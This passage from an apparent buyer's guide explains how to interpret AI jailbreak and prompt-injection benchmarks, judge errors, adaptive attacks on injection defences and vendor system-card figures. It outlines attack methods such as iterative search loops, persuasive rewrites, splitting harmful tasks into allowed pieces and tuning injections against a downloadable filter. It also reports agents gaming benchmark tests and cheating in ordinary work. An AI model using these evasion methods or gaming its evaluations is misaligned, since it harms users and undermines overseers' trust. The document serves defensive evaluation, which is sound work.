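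The choice of judge can change which of two models appears more resistant to a jailbreak. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a jailbreak with a rule-based judge, it succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

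α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

### The AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark

AILuminate is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025 as a draft, version 0.5. The text version works as follows:

1. Testers send the model 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to privacy. A judge model labels each answer violating or non-violating, and the share of non-violating answers is the baseline safety score.
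2. Software rewrites every prompt using each of a set of publicly known jailbreak tactics, such as role play or putting the request in code. The same judge labels the new answers.
3. The testers subtract the score under attack from the baseline. They call the difference the "resilience gap".

A smaller version tests models that accept images, using 400 prompts and two tactics.

| Version 0.5 | Models tested | Average baseline score | Average score under attack | Resilience gap |
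|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 39 | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 points |
| Text and image | 5 | 83.3% | 58.0% | 25.3 points |

All 39 text models scored lower under attack. The benchmark converts scores into five grades, from Poor to Excellent, and 35 of the 39 models dropped by at least one grade. Excellent requires at most 0.1% violating answers, but the other four grades are relative to a reference model. For example, Good means a violation rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference model's. If the reference model were more secure, some models would get lower grades for the same answers.

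Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gap depends heavily on the mix of tactics. The least effective tactic for text had almost no effect overall, while each of the others cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points. Because all tactics count equally, adding a dozen weak ones would shrink the gap without making any model more secure.

The judge's errors are a bigger problem. Using one judge to score both halves of the comparison doesn't make it strict if the judge makes more mistakes on one half than on the other, although MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents it as strict for that reason. Goel and colleagues checked the judge on 921 labelled items altered with the same attack techniques. The judge passed 17.1% of the violating answers and flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. With those error rates, a model that never gave a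 violating answer would still score only about 70% under attack.

Under attack, the judge labelled 39.9% of answers as violating, but with a TPR of 82.9% and an FPR of 29.7%, the formula for the true rate gives about 19%. The formula doesn't work for the baseline, where the judge labelled only 20.1% of answers as violating, fewer than its false alarms alone should have produced. Its FPR must therefore have been lower on the baseline answers, but the published error rates don't show how much lower. If it had made no mistakes on those answers, the true violation rates would be 20% before the attacks and 19% during them, leaving almost no average gap.

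That extreme case is unlikely, and some tactics lowered some models' scores by far more than judge error could easily explain. But nobody can calculate the true size of the gap from the published figures. Goel and colleagues say the judge is less accurate than they would accept for version 1.0 but still gives a stable enough signal for grading.

MLCommons has since become more cautious. In February 2026 it published version 0.7 with the words "This is not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that they hadn't yet analysed the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack, and that publishing comparative results without this analysis "would risk misleading interpretation". Instead, they classify attacks by how they manipulate the model,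 placing each prompt in exactly one category so that future versions can sample evenly across the categories. They point out that without a scheme like this, a better score in a new release might mean only that the attacks had changed. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed the jailbreak benchmark as a version 0.5 draft.

The boiler company would learn little from version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, even if its judge were perfect. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* says that one aim of AILuminate is to inform purchasers, but the jailbreak test covered only models with open weights, and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists the results without the models' names. The attacks are single messages from a user who wants harmful text, whereas the company's main worry is a stranger's email that hijacks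 the assistant. Version 0.7 explicitly excludes that kind of attack, which is called indirect prompt injection. Goel and colleagues also say that their grades do not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

Many of these weaknesses are common. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in January 2026. They defined safety broadly, so the collection includes tests for bias and toxic language as well as for attacks. They coded each benchmark on the kinds of risk it could detect, how it measured them, and how it connected those measurements to real-world harm.

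They sorted the kinds of risk by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

| Kind of risk tested | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood, tested with predefined prompts or triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Anticipated but not fully understood | 33 | 16% |
| Documented in other research but rarely treated as a safety problem | 5 | 2% |
| Unforeseen | 2 | 1% |

A benchmark in the first row is useful for checking whether a vendor has dealt with last year's jailbreaks, but a good score is not reliable evidence about attacks that weren't in the test. Only 34% of the benchmarks explicitly specified which risks they covered, and 89% used fixed data. 68% tested the model with single messages, although real attackers can continue the conversation.

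Yu and colleagues also found that most benchmarks measure neither the likelihood of harm nor its severity. For 79% of them, the main or only result was a simple proportion, such as the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer. Some benchmark papers presented this as the probability of unsafe behaviour, although it holds only for inputs from the same source, as with the boiler company's 200 emails. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

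Yu and colleagues recommend combining a benchmark's failure rate with estimates of how often prompts like the benchmark's occur in real use and how much each failure costs. This is essentially how the boiler company calculates expected yearly loss. In their example, systems with similar benchmark scores differed about tenfold in implied risk once they accounted for how common the prompts were. They also suggest treating the benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges. The advice is sensible, but a buyer will struggle to find the data, especially on attacks that nobody noticed.

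Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, has proposed a way to grade jailbreaks by severity. The proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. A benchmark that used such ratings could score a jailbreak that gives a novice real help with a weapon as more severe than one that produces a rude poem.

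### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) built BenchRisk, a benchmark for evaluating other benchmarks. They studied 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead a decision-maker, along with 196 measures that would help prevent this.

Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, and BenchRisk assumes that it will happen unless the benchmark's authors have taken steps to address it. For example, developers can tune their models to a benchmark if they can run it as often as they like. This failure has a severity of 0.8, so the starting risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points and converts them to a score out of 100 on each of five dimensions: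 longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility.

The benchmarks scored worst on longevity. Twenty-four of the 26 scored 28 or lower, mostly because academics publish their test questions so that others can check the work. Developers can then train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and a buyer can't tell whether a model resists attacks in general or has just seen these ones before. Some designers keep their questions private for this reason, and a few evaluators are trying to run confidential tests inside secure hardware.

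AILuminate scored highest on BenchRisk, with an average of 74 and a longevity score of 75. Those scores apply to the version 1.0 safety benchmark, which has a hidden set of official prompts, and not to the jailbreak draft, which took its 1,200 prompts from a public practice set. At least one researcher worked on both BenchRisk and AILuminate. The scoring also relies heavily on judgement. When five of the BenchRisk researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 measures. A high BenchRisk score is therefore an informed opinion that a benchmark's designers took precautions, and it doesn't establish that the benchmark predicts anything about attacks on a buyer.

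### Perfect scores without doing the work

Scoring on benchmarks for agents can fail completely, even though software can often check the outcome directly, for instance whether a file exists or an email went out. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed this with an agent that exploited weaknesses in the tests. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on one called GAIA and 73% on one called OSWorld, without solving any of the tasks.

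The result shows that a high score on these benchmarks was not, by itself, evidence that a model had done the tasks. It doesn't show that any vendor obtained its scores this way, and the benchmarks tested ability rather than security. Buntz notes that companies quote such scores in press releases. A buyer who reads "98%" in a brochure can't tell whether the model did the tasks.

A score can also mislead when the vendor is honest, because agents sometimes cheat without being told to. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the firm's tests, reports how often they do. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios of ordinary work.

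Security scores have a similar problem. An assistant that never opens the stranger's email can't obey it, so it would look perfectly secure on a test that counts only successful hijackings. Before relying on a score in sales material, a buyer should ask what share of legitimate tasks the model completed in the same test. The buyer should also ask who ran the test, which benchmark version and model settings they used, and whether anyone read a sample of the transcripts to see how the model got its results.

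### When two success rates can be compared

A buyer choosing between vendors will often have an attack success rate for each, but from different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set out conditions for comparing such rates. They treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as a clinical trial estimates a drug's effect on patients in general. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, as did Huang and colleagues' comparison of 392 answers with one. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each test measures the quantity it is meant to measure.

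To state the underlying quantity exactly, they define a probabilistic threat model with three components,

M = (s, D, C)

where s is the true criterion for success, D is the distribution of goals that attackers pursue, and C is the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources. For a buyer, the argument comes down to five checks:

- Success: both tests count the same behaviour as a successful attack.
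- Goals: the requests or hijacking targets come from the same population, and achieving them would really be harmful.
- Conditions: the attackers had the same access and effort, and the models ran with comparable settings and safeguards.
- Counting: both rates are per attempt, or both are for at least one success in the same number of attempts.
- Judging: the judge makes errors at similar rates on both models, or someone has corrected for the difference.

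A larger sample won't fix a failure on any of these checks, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. Scores that look comparable can still fail them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's 4.7% and Claude Fable 5.1's 0.1% attack success rates for single injection attempts come from different Gray Swan benchmarks, so they don't establish that the newer model is 47 times harder to hijack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code, so many published rates can't be checked.

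The conditions apply only to comparisons of rates. If a tester gets a model to disclose a customer's file, the model has a vulnerability, regardless of how many attempts the test included.

### What benchmarks do well

Benchmark scores are still useful to buyers, although some practitioners would ignore them and judge only how a vendor builds its models. A well-run benchmark covers most of the five checks at once because it runs the same attacks on every model, under the same conditions, and counts the results in the same way. Judge error remains, but testers can measure it by having people label a sample of answers from each model.

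Repeatability is useful even if the absolute numbers mean little. Suppose a vendor updates its model and the success rate on an unchanged test rises from 2% to 9%. If the test is large enough to rule out chance, the model or its safeguards have probably got worse, and the buyer can ask the vendor what changed. An improvement is harder to interpret, because the vendor may have trained against the test.

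A common scale also lets buyers see differences they would miss in vendors' separate reports. Gray Swan tests how well 54 models resist jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical weapons, and keeps the test items private. The chance that a single attempt would succeed was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This comparison is fairer than one between figures from separate system cards, though the ranking could change with more attempts.

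Benchmarks are best at exposing very weak models. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The highest cost was more than a hundred times the lowest. Errors of the size discussed above could easily reverse the ranking of two models a few points apart, but they are unlikely to produce a difference that large. The gap was also wide in the AILuminate draft, where one of the five image models gave a violating answer every time the testers used a particular tactic and another never did.

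Bad results on known attacks are more informative than good ones, because the attacks are public and anybody can copy them. If the boiler company finds a benchmark of email injections that resembles its own use, it can rule out the worst performers. It still won't know how the remaining models would handle new attacks.

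## What happens when attackers adapt

The attacks in a benchmark are old by the time anyone runs it, so developers can study them before building a defence. A real attacker studies the finished defence and keeps changing the attack until something works. To measure how well a model resists this, testers have to adapt their attacks in the same way.

Suppose a salesperson offers the boiler company a filter that scans incoming emails for injections, and says it caught 99% of them in tests. The figure's meaning depends on where the attacks came from. The testers may have replayed a public collection, which is a static test, or they may have developed new attacks against an unprotected model and then sent those through the filter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test of the second kind on Google's Gemini 2.0 and calls it non-adaptive, because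 nobody revises the attacks once the defence is in place. In an adaptive test, the attackers see what the filter blocks, rewrite their emails and try again.

### Twelve defences that had looked almost perfect

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had kept attack success rates close to zero in their developers' own tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

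All the attacks follow the same loop:

1. Propose one or more attacks.
2. Send them to the defended model and score how close each one came.
3. Keep the most promising.
4. Use those to write the next attacks.

The team ran this loop in four ways. A gradient method uses the model's internal numbers to work out which tokens to change, so it needs white-box access. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model that the researchers keep training on its successes and failures against the defence. A search method stores past attempts and has a language model write variations on the better ones. For the fourth, the team offered people prize money to attack the defence.

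The search method gives the clearest comparison because the team ran it on the same simulated office tasks with and without each of seven defences. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The static column shows how often one standard attack template worked.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
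|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

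PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the assistant completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without. Even then, an attacker who got through typically needed 46 tries instead of 13, which is little extra work with a computer program. The static attack also poorly predicted how vulnerable the models themselves were. It never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, yet the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

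The other five defences did no better. One of them, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained on examples of injections. In its developers' tests, static attacks from the same set of office tasks succeeded only 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The team tested the other four defences on different tasks, so those results can't be ranked against the ones in the table. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request in the test.

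Some defences rely on secrecy. MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise. If the model takes the same action both times, the incoming text probably caused it. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know the defence existed and 95% of the time when the attacker had full details. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but MELON's inventors had published its design.

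Many of the successful injections didn't look like attacks because they presented the attacker's task as a routine step in the user's work. A genuine supplier might ask the boiler company to update a delivery address before confirming an order, so a filter strict enough to stop every fake version of that email will also stop some real ones.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers advantages. The search could use each filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending emails could not see, and the team assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power. They wanted to learn whether attackers can break a defence, not how much effort that would take. They still think filters are worth having, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. They left out CaMeL and similar designs, which set the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks could not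 have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios.

### How rarely defenders test this way

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result seven months earlier, from a narrower experiment. The researchers used 100 test cases to test eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna 7B and six of them on one built on Llama 3 8B. Both are small open models. The attacker had white-box access to the model and the defence, and used it to compute a string of tokens to add to each injection.

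Every defence failed more than half the time once the attacker adapted. The Llama agent had seemed fairly safe even without a defence, since the original injections worked on it only 9% of the time. One defence, a detector, flagged 61 of the 100 original injections. After the attacker optimised the injections against it, the detector flagged one for the Vicuna agent and ten for the Llama agent.

An attacker can't compute such strings directly against a model whose weights the vendor keeps private, but the boiler company's filter may be easier to study. Zhan and colleagues defeated a small detector from Protect AI that anyone can download. An attacker could test emails on a copy of it and send the company only the ones that got past.

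Few people who invent defences run tests like these. The defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed in November 2026 included 20 meant to keep a model following its rules. Five came with a full adaptive evaluation, seven with a partial one and eight with none. Deciding what counts as full takes judgement, and the two reviewers agreed less often on this question than on most others.

Even an adaptive evaluation may not be enough if the defence's inventors run it. Zhou and colleagues note that the evaluation of Circuit Breakers included adaptive attacks, yet Nasr and colleagues later broke the defence completely. Inventors are probably less willing than outsiders to spend many weeks trying to break their own defence. Zhou and colleagues want testers to state the threat model, give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, and report how much computing and how many queries the attack used.

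### People against programs

For the fourth version of their loop, Nasr and colleagues held a public competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges. They wrote injections one at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed them. The organisers disguised the models' names and didn't say which challenges had a defence, but participants still beat all 40.

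The team compared people with the search program on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them within its 800 tries. This comparison favours the people, because many of them attacked each scenario independently and the program had only one run. But one participant who attempted all 29 did better than the program, succeeding in 75%, while two others who attempted them all did worse.

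Success rates per submission are much harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. This is probably because different people submitted to the two challenges, or the same people had improved between them, since the filter is very unlikely to have made the model easier to hijack. Nasr and colleagues warn that most submissions to an open competition may come from beginners or from people who repeatedly send the same text. The same caution applies to the larger competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025, where only 3.4% of attempts succeeded but participants eventually broke every model.

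Gray Swan now holds competitions regularly and adds the successful attacks to its benchmarks, so a score can quickly go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers have a 2.8% chance of hijacking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model's successor, Claude Fable 5.1, reports 6.5% for Fable 5 on a newer version of the benchmark, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The figure for Claude Opus 5 also rose, from 2.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic changed the test settings too, and now lets an older model answer requests that its classifiers block, but this made little difference to the success rates.

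### Fable 5.1, the most and least robust

The same system card describes Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. However, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an independent study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found Fable 5.1 less robust than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The study tested the three models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybercrime to bad financial advice, and automated the attacks using an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

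Franco used four kinds of attack. Static attacks use six fixed disguises for the request, such as a code or a role-play template. Persuasion attacks rewrite the request once, without feedback, to make it sound legitimate. Iterative attacks use each refusal to rewrite the prompt and try to get past it. Tree-search attacks do this along several branches at once and drop the weak ones.

Five judge models from five companies then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four of them rated the answer harmful. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one of them agreed with almost everything the attack software flagged.

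| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative rewriting (only some of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The static rates look too low next to the others because each disguise counts as a separate attempt, while a whole tree of prompts counts as one. Against Opus 4.8, the disguises succeeded 80 times, so they worked on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. That is a fairer figure to compare with tree search's 8.52%, which is still much higher.

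Only the combined row compares all three models fairly. In those two tests, Fable 5.1 gave 856 more harmful answers than Fable 5, and 564 of the additional answers, about two-thirds, came from the persuasion attack. That attack uses a single well-worded message, yet it was almost as effective against Fable 5.1 as a tree search. Most of the newer model's apparent decline therefore has nothing to do with attackers who adapt.

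Fable 5's lead in the tree search may also be partly due to unanswered prompts. It answered only 56.1% of the prompts in the two tests combined, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. One possible reason, described in the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, is that Anthropic's classifiers screened prompts to Fable 5 for certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, and the API returned a refusal when a prompt was flagged. Among answered prompts, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The persuasion gap remained, with success rates of 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5% in the same order.

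The ranking of Fable 5.1 below Fable 5 is open to serious doubt because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer attacker model, which may have been better at persuasion. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised the success of every kind of attack, whereas the gap between the two models in tree-search success was zero among answered prompts. But the study's figures for those prompts are 12.1% and 9.7%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco hasn't done it. The ranking of Fable 5.1 below Opus 4.8 is also fragile, because it reverses if only one or two judges have to agree that an attack succeeded.

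Franco's ranking and Anthropic's claim can both be true, because Franco measured resistance to jailbreaks, while Gray Swan's benchmark measures resistance to indirect injections. A model can get better at ignoring instructions that third parties plant in its input while getting worse at refusing harmful requests from users. Anthropic's own results are consistent with Franco's. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful requests, down from 96.9% for Fable 5, and Anthropic's reviewers found the new model somewhat easier to persuade when a harmful request was made to seem legitimate.

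The benchmark attacks were also static. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. This is fairer, because competitors tailor their attacks to the models they target, but it means that nobody had tailored these attacks to Fable 5.1. On coding tasks, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that revises its attempts. Without Anthropic's extra injection detectors, the attacker succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5 and the same number against Fable 5.1, so this test did not show the improvement from 6.5% to 1.0% seen on the static benchmark.

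The injection results matter more to the boiler company than Franco's do, because its main worry is an email from a stranger. If the company also offers the assistant through a public chat window, both sets of results matter.

### Had anyone jailbroken Fable 5?

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the hacker used several agents to write the prompts and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

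The two sides disagreed about some facts, but mostly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Those safeguards are separate classifiers, which keep working when someone talks the model out of a refusal. Anthropic said the hacker had only coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, a known weakness of nearly all language models. However, people usually use the word "jailbreak" for getting a model to continue past its refusals.

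Each side had an interest in its own definition, but Anthropic's distinction is reasonable. A model that explains in general terms how explosives work does much less damage than one that guides somebody through making them. Anthropic now grades jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. It has found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 by that standard. Under Franco's rule, which requires four of five judges to call an answer harmful, Fable 5 failed 620 times.

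Jailbreaks are even harder to define when an attacker splits a task into innocent pieces. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had divided a hacking task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those ten ended with a working exploit. Anthropic did not count these as jailbreaks because a weaker model had supplied the critical steps, though an attacker would still have the exploit.

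Evaluators could also measure how useful a model remains after a jailbreak. Jailbreaks often wrap a request in so much distraction that the model does the work badly. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the larger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. The strongest known jailbreak against deployed classifiers evaded them almost perfectly and barely reduced the models' performance. Those experiments predate Fable 5, so they don't show that its classifiers would have failed, but they are a reason not to assume that separate classifiers are enough.

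The boiler company has to write its own definition of a successful attack, such as any customer's data reaching anyone else, and check a vendor's figures against it, because none of these definitions quite fits. For example, an email might make the company's assistant send a hundred customer records to a stranger. A definition limited to bioweapons would not count that attack, and a judge model given only the text of the assistant's reply might not flag it as harmful.

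### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the attack is possible. Apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge, the success rate in an adaptive test is therefore a lower bound:

measured success rate ≤ success rate of the best attacker with the same access and budget

Nobody knows what the best attacker could do, so nobody knows how far a test's result is from the real risk. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, the search program failed in nine of the 29 scenarios after up to 800 tries each, but people succeeded in all nine. A tester who had only the program might have reported those nine as secure.

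A report that an attack failed is informative only if it states who tried, what they knew and how hard they worked. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, roughly two weeks' work for one person. It sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works on many different tasks. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use, but Anthropic doesn't say how long this took or how many of the prompts were written by a program. Zhou and colleagues cite a much larger effort on an earlier Anthropic prototype with classifiers, in which people spent an estimated 3,000 hours and also found no universal jailbreak. This is much better evidence of resistance to attack than two weeks of failed attempts, but it applies only to that prototype and that definition of success.

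The spread in results among the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios shows that hours don't measure skill. Access also matters, because a tester who sees the agent's reasoning after every attempt learns much faster than a stranger who sees only whether the boiler company replies. A high success rate in an adaptive test therefore shows what a capable attacker could do under the test's conditions, but it doesn't predict how many such attackers will target a boiler company.

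Adaptive tests are useful to ordinary buyers, although some people consider them too harsh. They would be too harsh if every attacker had to start from nothing against a system they couldn't see, but an attacker can practise in private by connecting the same vendor's model to an imitation inbox. The company would see only the final email, so limiting how often one address can write to the assistant would not slow the practice.

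When a salesperson says that a filter catches 99% of injections, the company should ask whether anyone attacked it adaptively, how many tries the attackers had, whether they could see the filter's decisions, and how many genuine emails it blocked at the same setting. If the testers only replayed a public collection of injections, the filter may still be worth buying to keep out amateurs, but the company shouldn't give the assistant any extra permissions because of it.

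## What vendors report about their own models

Few buyers can pay people to attack a model for weeks before they decide whether to use it. The vendor has normally done some of this testing already and publishes the results in the model's system card. Anthropic issues a card with every release, covering the model's abilities, its safeguards and the company's decisions about deploying it. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has more than 190 pages, and about seven of them deal with prompt injection. Those pages contain dozens of attack success rates, so if a buyer asks for a single rate, the vendor can choose the most favorable one.

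### Reading a security figure

A rate in a system card means little without five other facts:

- Surface: the setting in which the model meets the attack. Anthropic reports separately on writing code, calling tools, operating a computer through its screen and browsing the web.
- Attempts: how many tries the attacker had, and whether the rate counts tries or scenarios.
- Attacker: a fixed list of old attacks, a program that adapts or a skilled person, and whether they could practise on the test scenarios.
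- Safeguards: whether any were running, and whether the buyer will get the same ones.
- Configuration: the exact model version, its thinking setting and the software around it.

The same test can make a model look much safer or riskier, depending on how the vendor counts attempts. Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, tried to hijack Opus 5 on coding tasks, making 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or 0.56%. Those successes came in 13 scenarios, so an attacker with 200 tries succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios.

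Anthropic's probes scan incoming content for planted instructions before the model acts on it. They reduced the 13 scenarios to four. Anthropic runs these probes in many of its own products, but the boiler company is building its own assistant over the API. It should plan around the figure without safeguards unless the vendor confirms that the same protections will run on its requests.

The card's introduction can mislead readers on this point. Anthropic says there that its evaluations include safeguards unless otherwise specified, but it doesn't disclose the exception for the main injection benchmark until about 60 pages later.

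### Claude Opus 4.6, from 0% to 78.6%

In February 2026, Anthropic published the following attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6. Extended thinking was on, except where noted.

| Surface and attacker | One attempt, no safeguards | All attempts, no safeguards | All attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade, 200 attempts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, older version of Shade, 200 attempts | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
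| Computer use, stronger version of Shade, 200 attempts | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Browser, Anthropic's own attacker, 10 attempts | 0.29% | 2.06% | 0.77% (thinking off) |

The coding rate of 0% and the computer-use rate of 17.8% come from tests with different scenarios, although VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported them as results of "that same attack". Anthropic had also asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker for computer use because the old one no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking on. In the second and third rows of the table, which have the same surface, model and number of attempts, the stronger attacker raised the rate from 0% to 78.6%. Part of the difference between coding and computer use may therefore come from the attackers.

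The computer-use rates for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, as in the earlier test of Opus 4.5, so 78.6% is probably 11 scenarios out of 14 and 57.1% is probably eight. If so, the safeguards protected three more scenarios, which is too few to be a strong basis for predicting how much they would help anyone else. Opus 4.6 resisted single attempts on this surface better than Opus 4.5, with 17.8% succeeding compared with 28.0%, but within 200 attempts Shade broke 78.6% of scenarios with either model.

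Opus 4.6's perfect score on coding is also limited evidence, because the test appears to have used only 40 scenarios. The other models' attack success rates within 200 attempts are all multiples of one fortieth. Zero successes in 40 scenarios is still consistent with the same attacker succeeding in 7% of new ones. In July, Anthropic published Shade's results on 40 coding scenarios for a later model, Opus 4.8. The attacker succeeded in 23 of them with thinking on and 38 with it off. Either Opus 4.8 was far easier to hijack than Opus 4.6, or the attack had become much stronger, and a buyer who chose Opus 4.6 in February because of the 0% had no warning of either. A stronger attack seems likelier, because Anthropic had been making its tests harder.

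The browser results include a trade-off between blocking attacks and avoiding false alarms. Anthropic introduced new safeguards with Opus 4.6 and noted that the new model with the new safeguards did better than the old model with the old ones. Attackers broke 0.77% of scenarios instead of 1.03%. But Opus 4.6 with the old safeguards did better still, at 0.26%. These differences amount to one to three scenarios out of 389, so they could be chance. Anthropic had a good reason to switch anyway, because the new safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic, and people soon turn off a filter that keeps interrupting legitimate work.

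Anthropic expects lower rates in real deployments than in the computer-use test, because the test's attacker had optimised its attacks against Claude, the model always came across the planted text, and the scenarios were simpler than real work. These are reasonable points, so neither 78.6% nor 0% is a forecast for the boiler company.

### Opus 5 and the Fable models

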